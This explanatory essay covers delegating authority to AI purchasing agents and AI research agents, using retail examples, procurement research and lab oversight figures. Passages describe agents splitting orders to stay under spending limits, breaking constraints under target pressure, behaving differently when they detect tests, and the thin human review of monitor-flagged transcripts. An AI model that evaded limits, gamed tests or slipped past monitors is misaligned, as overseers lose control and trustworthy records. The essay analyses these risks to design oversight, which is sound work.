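A backup can't recover money that the retailer has already spent on stock, but the retailer can limit the amount by starting small. To change the formula its agent uses for reorders, it could first apply the new formula to products that make up 5 percent of its spending, and compare them for a month with similar products under the old formula. A fault that would add £19,000 a week of unneeded stock across the whole business would then add less than £1,000 a week. The software should require a person's approval before it extends the change to each further group of products, because an agent as fast as Knight Capital's router could otherwise change every group before anyone had looked at the first.

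Starting small doesn't work for every decision. If the agent sends confidential prices to three suppliers instead of thirty, the retailer still can't get them back. The agent can prepare such a message, but a person should send it.

The retailer can move half of its purchasing to one supplier in stages. The board might first commit £1 million a year, then £4 million, then the full £10 million, deciding separately each time. Before the first stage begins, it should write down the conditions for continuing, such as 98 percent of deliveries arriving on time. By the second stage, staff will have learned the supplier's systems and some will have staked their reputations on the move, so it will be harder to judge the results fairly. The commitment should stay at its current level unless the board actively approves the next stage. The agent shouldn't be able to start a new stage itself, even if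 every order fits within its daily spending cap.

Committing in stages helps only if the retailer can still go back. Its old suppliers may give its delivery slots to other customers once its orders stop. The retailer could keep buying a tenth of the £10 million from them. If switching saves the expected 3 percent, this would cost about £30,000 a year, which is cheap if it keeps the old suppliers willing to take the business back.

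The retailer should also negotiate its exit terms before it signs, while the supplier still wants the contract. The terms should cover the notice period, the fee and any stock already on order. The retailer's board should decide who may cancel and which delivery figures would justify it. Otherwise, managers could spend the seven months in which the exit clause is useful arguing about whether deliveries are bad enough to cancel.

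### When to stop waiting

Bezos suggested in Amazon's next annual letter making most decisions with about 70 percent of the information you wish you had. He argued that waiting for 90 percent is usually too slow, and that mistakes may do less harm than expected if a company is good at correcting them. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and nobody can measure what share of the information they have. The advice also depends on being able to correct the mistake, so it suits a contract the company can leave for £20,000 much better than one it can't leave.

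For a £500 soap order, even a short pilot would cost more than the worst plausible mistake. Waiting can also be irreversible. If the retailer waits until December to see which toy children want, it will find out too late for most of the Christmas sales.

Pindyck notes that a firm may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. The retailer's pilot carries a similar risk because the supplier might sign with a rival during the two months, and the retailer would then lose both the £60,000 and the chance of a deal. Without an exit clause, the pilot would still be better than signing immediately unless the chance of losing the supplier was above about 60 percent.

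## Watching for small choices that add up to a strategic one

The retailer's board would closely examine a proposal to move half of all purchasing to one supplier, but the agent could make a similar change without proposing it. Suppose suppliers A and B each get half of the £6 million a year that the retailer spends on packaged food. Together they receive about 1,000 orders a month. The agent slightly prefers A, whose deliveries have been more punctual, and each month it gives A another two percentage points of the orders, or 20 out of 1,000. After 20 months, A has 90 percent of the orders.

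The retailer's existing checks would miss this. The orders average £500, well below the £2,000 limit, and total spending doesn't change, so the daily limit has no effect. The buyer who samples 60 orders a week sees about 18 from these two suppliers and finds nothing wrong with any of them. But B's sales to the retailer have fallen from £250,000 a month to £50,000, and B may have given its delivery slots to someone else. If A then stopped delivering for two weeks and B couldn't send extra, the retailer would be short of about £208,000 of goods, compared with £115,000 when it bought equally from both.

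### Strategies that nobody chose

*Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) describes a continuum from deliberate strategies, which an organization intends and then carries out, to emergent strategies, which are patterns that form from many separate actions without anyone planning the whole. One type in between is the "umbrella" strategy, in which leaders set broad boundaries and let other people decide what happens inside them. The retailer's authority table works in much the same way, and the shift toward A happened entirely inside its boundaries.

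The most serious criticism of overseeing decisions by level is that an organization may send every strategic proposal to its board and still get its strategy from orders that nobody escalates. According to Martin's summary, Langfield-Smith argued in a 1997 review that Anthony's separation of strategic, management and operational control might no longer be useful once companies gave employees more freedom to decide. Langfield-Smith also complained that some researchers confused the strategy a company intended with the one it ended up with. An agent with wide discretion over orders raises the same problem, and it makes far more decisions than an employee.

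Christensen and Donovan (2008) argue that a company's actual strategy lies in the criteria that people at all levels use to allocate resources day to day. If nobody ties those criteria to the intended strategy, the actual strategy can end up far from the intended one. They quote Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, as saying that strategic plans made at the top "always turn into sterile statements".

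The criticism is right about single decisions, but the levels are still useful. Twenty months of orders can amount to a strategic decision in Anthony's sense even though no single order does. The retailer can therefore apply the levels to totals as well as to individual decisions, though it is hard to know which totals to watch.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

The best-known example of an emergent strategy is Intel's, which the management scholar Robert Burgelman studied in depth. Intel started in 1968 as a maker of memory chips. By the early 1980s, Japanese companies were selling better memories for less, and Intel's leaders spent years looking for a way to keep charging a premium. In mid-1985, Andy Grove, then Intel's president, asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do. Moore answered that a newcomer would get Intel out of memories, and the two decided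 to do it themselves.

By then, much of the exit had already happened. Chipmakers build chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, and Intel's plants could process only a limited number. Production planners and finance staff met regularly to divide this capacity among products, favoring those with the highest margin per wafer. Microprocessors earned more than memories, which were losing money, so each round moved a little more capacity to microprocessors. When the leaders decided to leave the memory business, only one of Intel's eight plants was still making memories. In his memoir, which Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment* quotes at length, Grove wrote that the planners had done this "unbeknownst to us". Some of Intel's managers had spent the previous year arguing for a gigantic new memory factory.

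The planners' rule served Intel better than its leaders' judgment. The leaders were attached to the product that had made the company successful, while the rule was based only on margins. If Intel had reserved half its capacity for memory chips until top management agreed to change this, it would probably have lost more money. Drift can therefore be an improvement, and an organization that automatically reversed it would sometimes undo its best decisions.

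Intel may also have been lucky, as Burgelman suggested. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, a conference paper that builds on his work, points out that Intel could convert its memory plants to other chips fairly easily. It adds that financial criteria tend to hold back new ventures, which rarely show a good return until they have enough resources. A strict margin rule might have kept resources from microprocessors in the early 1970s, when they were a sideline with a small market. Intel's survival also took deliberate work by senior managers. According to *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (2019), they fundamentally reformed manufacturing in response to the company's weakness in production.

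The planners' rule also covered only wafers. When Intel decided to leave the memory business, memory chips brought in 4 percent of its sales but still took a third of its research spending, according to Innosight. Nobody had openly made a decision that would have applied to both wafers and research. Even after the decision to leave, the new head of the memory business persuaded Grove to finish developing a product that both of them knew Intel had no plans to sell. The exit took until mid-1986, and Intel needed another year to return to profit.

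Grove later considered those three years wasteful. Burgelman was less sure that a faster exit would have helped, because the delay may have kept Intel from changing too abruptly. One company's history can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that leaders can debate a strategic question for a year without knowing how far their own staff have already answered it. A sudden crisis is easier to recognize. When customers found a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994, the company offered everyone a replacement within several weeks (Stanford GSB, 1996).

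### Splitting purchases to stay under a limit

Unlike Intel's planners, people sometimes split a large decision on purpose to get around a limit. A store manager who may approve up to £1,000 of repairs might ask a builder to bill £1,800 of roof work as two £900 invoices. IACRC's *Red Flag*, part of a guide for corruption investigators, recommends looking for several awards to one company just below a limit, such as contracts for $49,000 where anything over $50,000 would need competition. Officials who do this may be breaking the law. Cavalieri's *Third parties’ opportunism and renegotiations in public contracts* describes manipulating a contract's value to gain discretion as illegal in Italy.

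*Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) looked for such behavior in Colombia, using every contract in the national electronic purchasing system from 2018 to March 2024. Colombian officials estimate the value of each contract themselves, and contracts above each of two thresholds require a more complicated form of auction. Ivars and Olave Cruz found more contracts than expected just below both thresholds and a gap just above them. The thresholds depend on an agency's budget. In 2019, for example, the lower one was about $7,100 for the smallest agencies and $11,000 for the next-smallest group. By comparing similar agencies that faced different thresholds, the researchers could tell how much of the bunching the thresholds had caused.

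An official can get under a threshold by lowering the estimate for a contract or splitting the contract into several. Lowering the estimate was the main method at the lower threshold, while splitting seems to have been more common at the higher one. To find split contracts directly, Ivars and Olave Cruz searched for contracts from the same agency with a similar type, date, value and duration.

In Colombia, researchers found almost no harm around the lower threshold. The government paid less on the manipulated contracts, and the number of bidders didn't fall. But *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that manipulated contracts in the Czech Republic were more likely to go to companies that hid their owners. The results may differ because Czech officials gained the power to choose in advance which companies would compete, while in Colombia even the smaller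 contracts went to auction.

Bunching can also mean that a limit is too strict. US federal contracts bunch at a threshold, and *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) found that contracts under more scrutiny turned out worse. An overseer who finds bunching should therefore ask what people were trying to avoid before adding another check.

No published case seems to show an AI agent splitting a purchase on its own initiative to stay under a limit. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), AI agents ran companies in a simulated supply chain and rarely broke the rules. Nearly all the violations were orders that a company couldn't pay for. If anything, the agents combined purchases into larger, less frequent orders rather than splitting them. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), three leading models each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks and made no budget errors.

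Still, a split order looks ordinary unless someone is searching for it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to hit a target in 40 scenarios. Some broke ethical, legal or safety constraints, and models often judged their own conduct unethical when asked afterwards. An agent could also split an order without seeing any conflict with the rules. If the retailer's agent needs £5,700 of wrapping paper and can't place an order above £2,000, it might see three orders of £1,900 as a good way to follow the rule.

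The ordering system can prevent this by adding up all orders for the same product from the same supplier in a week before it applies the £2,000 limit. The retailer should also count how many orders fall between £1,800 and £2,000. A sudden rise would suggest order splitting, even if the products or suppliers differ.

A cumulative limit needs similar care with dates. If the retailer set a limit for each calendar month, the agent could spend the whole amount on January 31 and again on February 1. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids this by checking rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals before each payment. It also counts money that the agent has reserved but not yet paid. Such a limit would cap the damage from an agent that keeps making small mistakes. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all nine requests to pay again for data it had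 already bought.

### A trigger for the supplier's share

A spending total still won't show the shift from B to A, because the retailer spends the same amount either way. The retailer needs a limit on A's share of that spending. If it sets the limit at 65 percent, A reaches 64 percent in month seven and passes the limit in month eight. At that point B is still selling the retailer about £170,000 of goods a month and has good reason to want the lost business back.

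A lower limit would catch the shift sooner but cause more false alarms. At 55 percent, the alarm would go off in month three. It would also go off whenever B missed a week of deliveries, because that would raise A's share for the month to about 62 percent, which is still below the 65 percent limit.

The retailer has to measure the change in A's share from a fixed starting point, which should be the 50 percent share it last approved. Only a person should be able to change that starting point. An alert for any monthly change of more than five points would never go off, because A gains only two points a month. Comparing A's share with its average over the previous six months doesn't work well either. If A steadily gains two points a month, its share is always seven points above that average, so an alert set at ten points wouldn't go off even when the share reached 90 percent.

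When A's share passes the limit, the system should hold it at 65 percent and send a buyer any order that would raise it, because stopping all orders would empty the shelves. The buyer can allow a temporary exception if B has run out of stock. The board decides A's long-term share, since it has reserved major shifts between suppliers for itself.

The board should treat the shift as if the agent had proposed it at the start, so A's existing 66 percent share isn't a reason to give it more. If A is 3 percent cheaper, raising its share from half of the orders to 90 percent would save £72,000 a year, which might justify the extra risk. The board could approve that increase and set a new limit, choose a smaller share, or go back to an equal split.

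The directors should also be wary of the delivery records. A supplier with more orders can deliver more often, which makes it more punctual and earns it still more orders. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* describes a similar loop inside companies, where a business that receives resources performs better and so seems to deserve more. By month eight, B may look unreliable partly because the agent has been ordering less from it, so someone should phone B and ask whether that is the case.

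### Choosing what to measure

Supplier share is only one total that small choices can move. The table gives five that the retailer might watch, with illustrative limits.

| Measure | How small choices could change it | When the board decides |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier share | Each order goes to the supplier with the slightly better record | One supplier passes 65 percent of a category that two had shared equally |
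| Price position | Prices rise by 0.25 percent a month more than competitors' | The gap has moved by 2 percentage points |
| Customer mix | Stores that are expensive to supply get fewer deliveries | A region's share of sales has fallen by a tenth |
| Headcount | The retailer doesn't replace buyers who leave | The buying team is two people smaller than the board last approved |
| Access rights | Each new task needs one more permission | The agent could choose a supplier, place an order and pay for it alone |

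The price limit would take eight months to reach. Headcount belongs on the list because the retailer can withdraw the agent's authority only while it still has enough buyers to take over the orders. The retailer should check what all the access rights allow in combination, since each may have seemed harmless when somebody granted it.

The measures should include decisions by staff and other software as well as the agent's. The retailer is equally dependent on A whoever placed the orders. At Zillow Offers, managers allegedly helped to speed up the buying, and a limit on the money tied up in homes might have forced an earlier decision.

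A short list of measures is better than a long one. If each measure has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any quarter, five measures will cause about one false alarm a year and forty will cause about eight. Directors who have dismissed several false alarms may not read the next report closely. Robert Simons, whose research Langfield-Smith reviewed, proposed that senior managers with a clear strategy personally follow one control system, and follow several only in a crisis.

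But a short list will miss any change that nobody thought to measure. Intel could have tracked each product's share of its wafers, but its leaders had little reason to do so while they still thought of Intel as a memory company. Once a year, the retailer could therefore give its records of spending, sales and staffing to someone who hasn't read its strategy, and ask that person to infer the strategy from them. That person might conclude that the retailer is turning into an online grocer with a few toy shops. If that surprises the directors, they should decide whether they want this change before the next year's orders add to it.

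## Deciding when an agent may have more authority

Suppose the retailer's agent works for a year without a serious mistake. The buyers are tired of approving orders just above the £2,000 limit, and one suggests raising it. The agent's record is a reason to agree, but how strong a reason depends on how many cases the record covers and how closely they resemble the ones the agent would take on next.

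### What a clean record can show

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails in any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

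$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disaster. For fewer cases, the exact bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

| Record with no serious failures | Cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
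|---|---|---|
| All reorders in a year | 40,000 | 0.0075% |
| Reorders in a year's weekly samples | 3,120 | 0.1% |
| Changes to terms and rules in a year | 600 | 0.5% |
| Strategic proposals in two years | 12 | 22% |

The first row applies only if a serious failure, such as an order that leaves several stores without bread, would be noticed even if nobody checked for it. For less visible mistakes, only checked orders count. Even the lowest bound allows three serious failures in the next 40,000 orders.

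*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticizes the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, which can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent. That figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, not the chance that the eleventh action will fail. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, that chance would be one in 12, or about 8 percent.

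Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using an upper bound as if it were the best estimate can lead to bad decisions. They recommend combining the record with what people already know. Suppose the directors expect half of the agent's strategic proposals to fail. If they give that expectation the weight of four past cases, 12 successes bring their estimate down to 2 in 16, or 12.5 percent. If they give it the weight of 20 past cases, the estimate is 10 in 32, or 31 percent. After only 12 proposals, the estimate still depends heavily on the directors' earlier opinions. After 40,000 successful orders, both starting points would give an estimate below 0.03 percent.

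### Why the record may mislead

Strategic proposals take a long time to show results. If it takes a year to tell whether a proposal worked, only six of the 12 have results after two years, and the upper bound rises to 39 percent. If the board rejected three of those six, only three results remain, and the bound rises to 63 percent.

The cases may not be independent. Suppose the 40,000 orders cover 200 groups of products, and a wrong pack size or a bad formula would make every order in a group wrong. The retailer then has closer to 200 independent cases, and the bound is 1.5 percent. Twelve strategic proposals that all assume food prices will keep falling may provide little more evidence than one.

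An agent's record also comes from a particular model with particular tools and instructions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the statistics of agent risk, warns that statistical guarantees about agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and can change substantially when those assumptions do.

A retailer that switches to a new model every year will get at most about six strategic proposals from each model, but 40,000 orders.

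Orders that buyers approved first show how well the agent and the buyers perform together, but a higher limit removes the buyers' check. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that sells agent controls, say they know of no way to close this gap from approval records alone. The retailer can narrow it by counting every order that a buyer rejects or corrects as a failure by the agent. It also has to allow for failures the buyers miss. If buyers catch a share *c* of failures, *n* orders with no rejections or corrections give an upper bound of about 3/(*cn*) on the agent's failure rate. At the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 40,000 such orders would give a bound of 0.055 percent, about seven times the figure in the table.

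Some agents may also behave differently during tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. More testing may not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that if a model switches to a single cautious policy whenever it detects a test, how much the tests can reveal no longer depends on how many are run. A thousand clean results might show only that the model recognized the tests. Real orders sampled after the agent has placed them are better evidence because the agent can't predict which ones a buyer will check.

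Kaur also requires test cases to represent the cases the system will handle in use. Forty thousand small orders represent next year's small orders, but they are weak evidence of how well the agent would handle a £60,000 toy order, and weaker still of how well it would decide whether to close a store.

### Substitutes for a strategic record

The board could collect more evidence by scoring the agent's forecasts. Five forecasts per proposal would give it 30 a year. But an agent that reports 90 percent confidence in each forecast and is right only 75 percent of the time would still get at least 26 of 30 right about one year in ten. Forecasts also test only part of the job. An agent might predict delivery times accurately and still propose the wrong strategy because it never considered keeping the old suppliers.

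In a back-test, the agent gets the information that was available before a past decision and recommends what to do. This can produce dozens of cases in a week. However, the model may have learned the outcome from its training data. If the decision is whether to stock up on flour in February 2020, the agent probably knows about the pandemic. Using only decisions made after the model's training ended avoids this problem but leaves few cases. The retailer also knows how its chosen supplier performed, but not how the suppliers it turned down would have performed.

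Simulations can supply thousands of cases, including suppliers that go bankrupt and competitors that cut prices. But the failure rate they measure depends on which conditions their designers included. A simulation based on Cisco's sales history in 2000 would probably not have included a 30 percent fall in one quarter. Simulations are therefore more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the agent risks the company's survival on one supplier in a simulated year, and does so again when the test is repeated, the board knows that the agent can make that mistake.

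All three methods can justify spending less time reviewing the parts of a proposal the agent handles well, such as its arithmetic, but none comes close to justifying letting the agent make a strategic decision without the board.

### Two proposals for adjusting authority

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes giving an AI system a share of the decision and changing that share as evidence comes in. The organization needs a second, independently validated method to fall back on. The action it takes is

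$$u = \alpha\,u_{AI} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{ref}$$

where $u_{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation, $u_{ref}$ is the fallback method's, and *α* is the AI's share of authority. If the agent wants 600 boxes, the old reorder formula gives 400, and *α* is 0.25, the retailer orders 450.

Dixon's policy sets *α* by using Bayes' rule to update its estimate of current conditions, then weighing the expected gain from following the AI against several penalties. One penalty rises when the estimate is uncertain, changes abruptly or implies large losses. The AI's stated confidence made no difference in Dixon's tests, which is sensible because models are often overconfident.

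Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each condition. When the AI became unreliable partway through, following it blindly lost 2.5 percent a year, while the policy gained 5.6 percent. With a consistently excellent AI, the policy earned 6.1 percent, but the AI alone would have earned 8.9 percent. The policy also beat five simpler policies in three of four conditions, although it was designed to maximize the score used to compare them.

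Dixon then replayed real market data with stored AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. As the quality of the AI's evidence improved, its share of authority rose from 26 to 76 percent, as intended. But the policy's Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Although Dixon was testing how authority responds to evidence rather than seeking a profitable strategy, the replay gives little reason to expect better decisions, and nobody has reported using the policy in a live business. The policy also suits quantities better than strategic choices, since a retailer can't average closing a store with keeping it open.

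In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes a simpler scheme with four tiers. In the first, AI assists a person. In the second, it produces work that a person reviews in full. In the third, people check a sample, starting at 20 percent, and in the fourth they handle exceptions and audit the work periodically. A type of task moves to the second tier after three work cycles with few errors and no critical ones, to the third after five such cycles, and to the fourth after eight. It moves down immediately after a critical error, after two cycles in a row with too many errors, or when the team no longer has time to check the work. Any team member can move it down without approval.

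Counting cycles wrongly favors strategic decisions, because an agent makes few of them per cycle. If a cycle lasts two weeks, as in Bara's example, the retailer's agent places about 4,600 orders in three cycles but probably drafts no more than one strategic proposal. Bara's other rules largely prevent this from causing harm, because work with high consequences always stays under full review, and work that is hard to verify stays in the first tier or becomes off limits to AI.

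Bara supports the scheme only with an argument and an invented story about a six-person software team. Bara acknowledges that nobody has tested it in the field and calls the thresholds estimates. The rule for moving down is still worth copying, because it takes little effort to try and an unnecessary week of extra checking is easy to reverse.

### Testing the reviewers

An agent's record is reliable only if the people who check its work catch its mistakes, so the retailer also needs seeded tests, which place deliberate errors among real cases to see whether the checkers find them.

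Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Screeners tend to miss more threats when threats are rare, as real ones are, and the added images keep them in practice and give them feedback. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), EU rules require screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

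Screeners caught 88 percent of the fake threats added to images at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, but some of the tests were unrealistic. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images of loose items in trays but only 8 percent of images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot fake images may score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

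Outside programs test clinical laboratories in the United States by sending them samples whose correct results the programs already know. Under the microbiology rules on eCFR, the government's online regulations, a score below 80 percent is unsatisfactory. Two unsatisfactory rounds in a row, or two out of three, count as unsuccessful performance. Staff must treat the samples like patients' specimens, and the analyst and the laboratory director must sign a statement that they did, according to a rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition* (2025). The statement matters because staff usually know which samples are tests. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) noted in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* that most programs work this way, and compared one such program with a blind version.

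The retailer could slip two altered orders a week into the buyer's sample of 60. These should be copies that exist only in the review system, so that a missed error never reaches a supplier. With about 100 tests a year, a measured catch rate of 80 percent would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. The retailer should also count the good orders that the buyer wrongly rejects, since a buyer who rejected everything would catch every error.

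For changes to terms and rules, one test proposal a month with a deliberate error might be enough, such as a reorder formula that confuses cases with bottles. If the purchasing director catches nine of the 12 errors in a year, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. Twelve tests are enough to identify a director who barely reads the proposals, but not to compare two careful directors.

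At the strategic level, the company secretary could plant one checkable error a year in a proposal, such as a saving counted twice, and correct it before the board votes. The directors should know that such tests happen but not when. The test shows whether anyone reads the figures, but not whether the directors have good judgment, because the secretary has no correct answer to compare it with.

### How many agents one person can supervise

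In management, the span of control is the number of people one person can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and conclude that the right number depends on how complex and critical the tasks are, but they don't give a figure. The retailer can estimate one from its own workload.

Investigating blocked orders takes 112 hours a year and checking the weekly samples takes 520, for a total of 632 hours. A buyer who works about 1,650 hours a year could therefore supervise two such agents, with some time to spare. The same buyer might supervise ten agents that only correct addresses. A thorough independent review of a strategic proposal takes 70 hours, so reviewing six proposals a year from one agent would take 420 hours of a senior person's time.

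The buyer needs the spare time because agents that run on the same model can fail together. If a bad update raised blocked orders from two a day to 60, the buyer would have 20 hours of investigation to do in one day. The retailer should set the span so that even then the buyer can at least stop both agents and keep the stores supplied.

AI companies already run far more agents than people could supervise one by one. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them. Reading every flagged transcript, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time staff. These figures show how little people can review, but they don't show whether that much review is enough for safety.

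### Rules for changing the limits

The retailer should write its rules for changing limits before anyone asks for a change. Otherwise, managers may set the standard at whatever the agent has just achieved.

| What happens | What the retailer does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No serious errors in 600 larger orders, chosen in advance | May raise the limit from £2,000 to £3,000 | The purchasing director |
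| Too many bad orders two months in a row, or a reviewer's catch rate below 80 percent | Returns to the previous limit | Any buyer |
| A serious error | Cuts the limit to £500 until someone finds the cause | Any buyer |
| The agent gets around a limit or alters its records | Suspends the agent and withdraws its credentials | Any buyer, or the software automatically |
| A new model, tool or set of instructions | Starts a new record | The purchasing director |

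The 600 orders should each be worth between £2,000 and £3,000, because the agent would gain authority over orders of that size. The buyers already approve these orders, so they can write down what they would order before seeing the agent's figure. If the agent makes no serious errors in the 600 orders, the upper bound on its rate of serious errors is 0.5 percent.

Choosing the cases in advance keeps a manager from giving an agent more authority because of a lucky run. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row to show a failure rate below 5 percent, and they restart the count after each rejection. But if the manager keeps waiting, an agent that fails exactly 5 percent of the time will eventually have such a run, after 392 approvals on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this problem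 for testing with a bound that testers can check after every case while still limiting the risk of stopping too early. The bound assumes that the cases are independent and come from conditions that don't change.

Even if the agent has a good record, a higher limit may not be worth having. Suppose the agent proposes 600 orders a year in this range. At five minutes each, approving them costs the retailer £1,500. If 0.5 percent of the orders were bad and each bad order lost £1,500, the three bad orders a year would cost £4,500. The true failure rate is probably lower, and the buyers would miss some bad orders anyway, but the higher limit may be worth it only if approvals are also causing delays.

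Some limits should stay fixed however well an agent performs. Taneja and Weber's system sorts actions into 33 classes and never lets an agent earn the right to perform 13 of them alone, including destructive commands and changes to access rights. Even if a clean record makes a mistake less likely, a deleted database is just as hard to recover. The retailer could reconsider its ban on deleting supplier records if it had a tested backup, because it could then restore them.

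To suspend the agent, the retailer needs at least two buyers who still know how to place the agent's 110 or so orders a day, which would take about nine hours at five minutes each. The agent should get its authority back when someone has found and fixed the cause of the suspension, not just because a month has passed without problems.

When a new model comes out, the retailer can run it alongside the old one for about four weeks, or 3,000 orders, while only the old one makes purchases. If the two agree on 2,900 orders, the buyers can review the other 100, plus a small sample of the rest in case both models made the same mistake. The new model can then take over a tenth of the products before it gets the rest. The retailer should also have its software supplier announce model changes in advance. Otherwise, it could be relying on the record of a model it no longer uses.

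## How AI companies divide research decisions between staff and agents

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, rely on AI agents more heavily than almost any other organization. Unlike the retailer's agent, which orders soap, their agents help build the next models, so a bad decision could affect the agents that staff would later use to find and correct it.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, uses the word "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research and development to agents. In Apollo's November 2026 report, Pistillo and colleagues divide handoff into execution, review and decision-making. Execution includes writing research code and preparing training data. Review includes monitoring agents for harmful behavior and checking the quality of their plans and results.

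They then split decision-making into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization is deciding whether to approve actions when a wrong decision would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as starting an expensive training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. In Fama and Jensen's terms, direction-setting is a kind of initiation and authorization is ratification, so a company can delegate direction-setting to agents and keep authorization with staff.

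Setting research direction includes both operational decisions, such as choosing which of forty similar experiments to run next, and strategic ones, such as committing a team to a new way of training models.

Companies have delegated execution more than any other part of research. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that companies are increasingly handing over deployment decisions too, but they acknowledge later in the report that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions and set the higher-level research directions.

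### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is the most widely reported figure on delegated research. Anthropic measured it on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress.

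| Level | Meaning | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI involvement to limited assistance | Under 10% |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Agents do large parts under close direction; people make the calls and put the pieces together | More than 64% |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Agents complete most of a task from a high-level request; people supervise, correct and approve the results | 26% |
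| AL5, full autonomy | Agents work without people | None |

At AL4, a person still chooses the problem, for example by asking an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and the agent chooses the experiments. The 26 percent figure therefore doesn't mean Claude sets a quarter of Anthropic's research agenda. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, gives choosing the direction of research as an example of what AI might do once it moves from collaborating to leading. Whether that happens depends on how broad the requests become, since "make the next model better at mathematics" leaves an agent much more to decide than "find out why this run crashed".

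IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI was leading. The steep rise since February is probably real, but the exact percentage deserves less confidence because an AI model assigned the ratings.

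### How Apollo estimates the share that people review

Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 agent transcripts each week, and people review about 50 of them. Anthropic also reports that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that the agents produce between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review between 0.00005 and 0.0001 percent of all transcripts, or at most one in a million. For OpenAI, they estimate that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding agents' runs go to a person for review.

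The Anthropic estimate counts only dedicated safety reviews on the company's most-used internal platform. A researcher who reads an agent's results before using them also reviews its work, and at AL4 people are supposed to approve the results. Software also screens agents' actions before they are carried out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story. That is more than 21,000 blocked actions in a month.

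Reading one transcript in a million could be enough if the monitors reliably picked the right ones. But the 50 that people read are the highest-priority flags, so they reveal little about what the monitors miss. Reading 50 random transcripts a week instead wouldn't help much, because even if people found no problems for a year, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of bad transcripts at about 0.12 percent, or more than 50,000 a week.

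Seeded tests would be more informative, and Apollo has run them on automated checks at both companies. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

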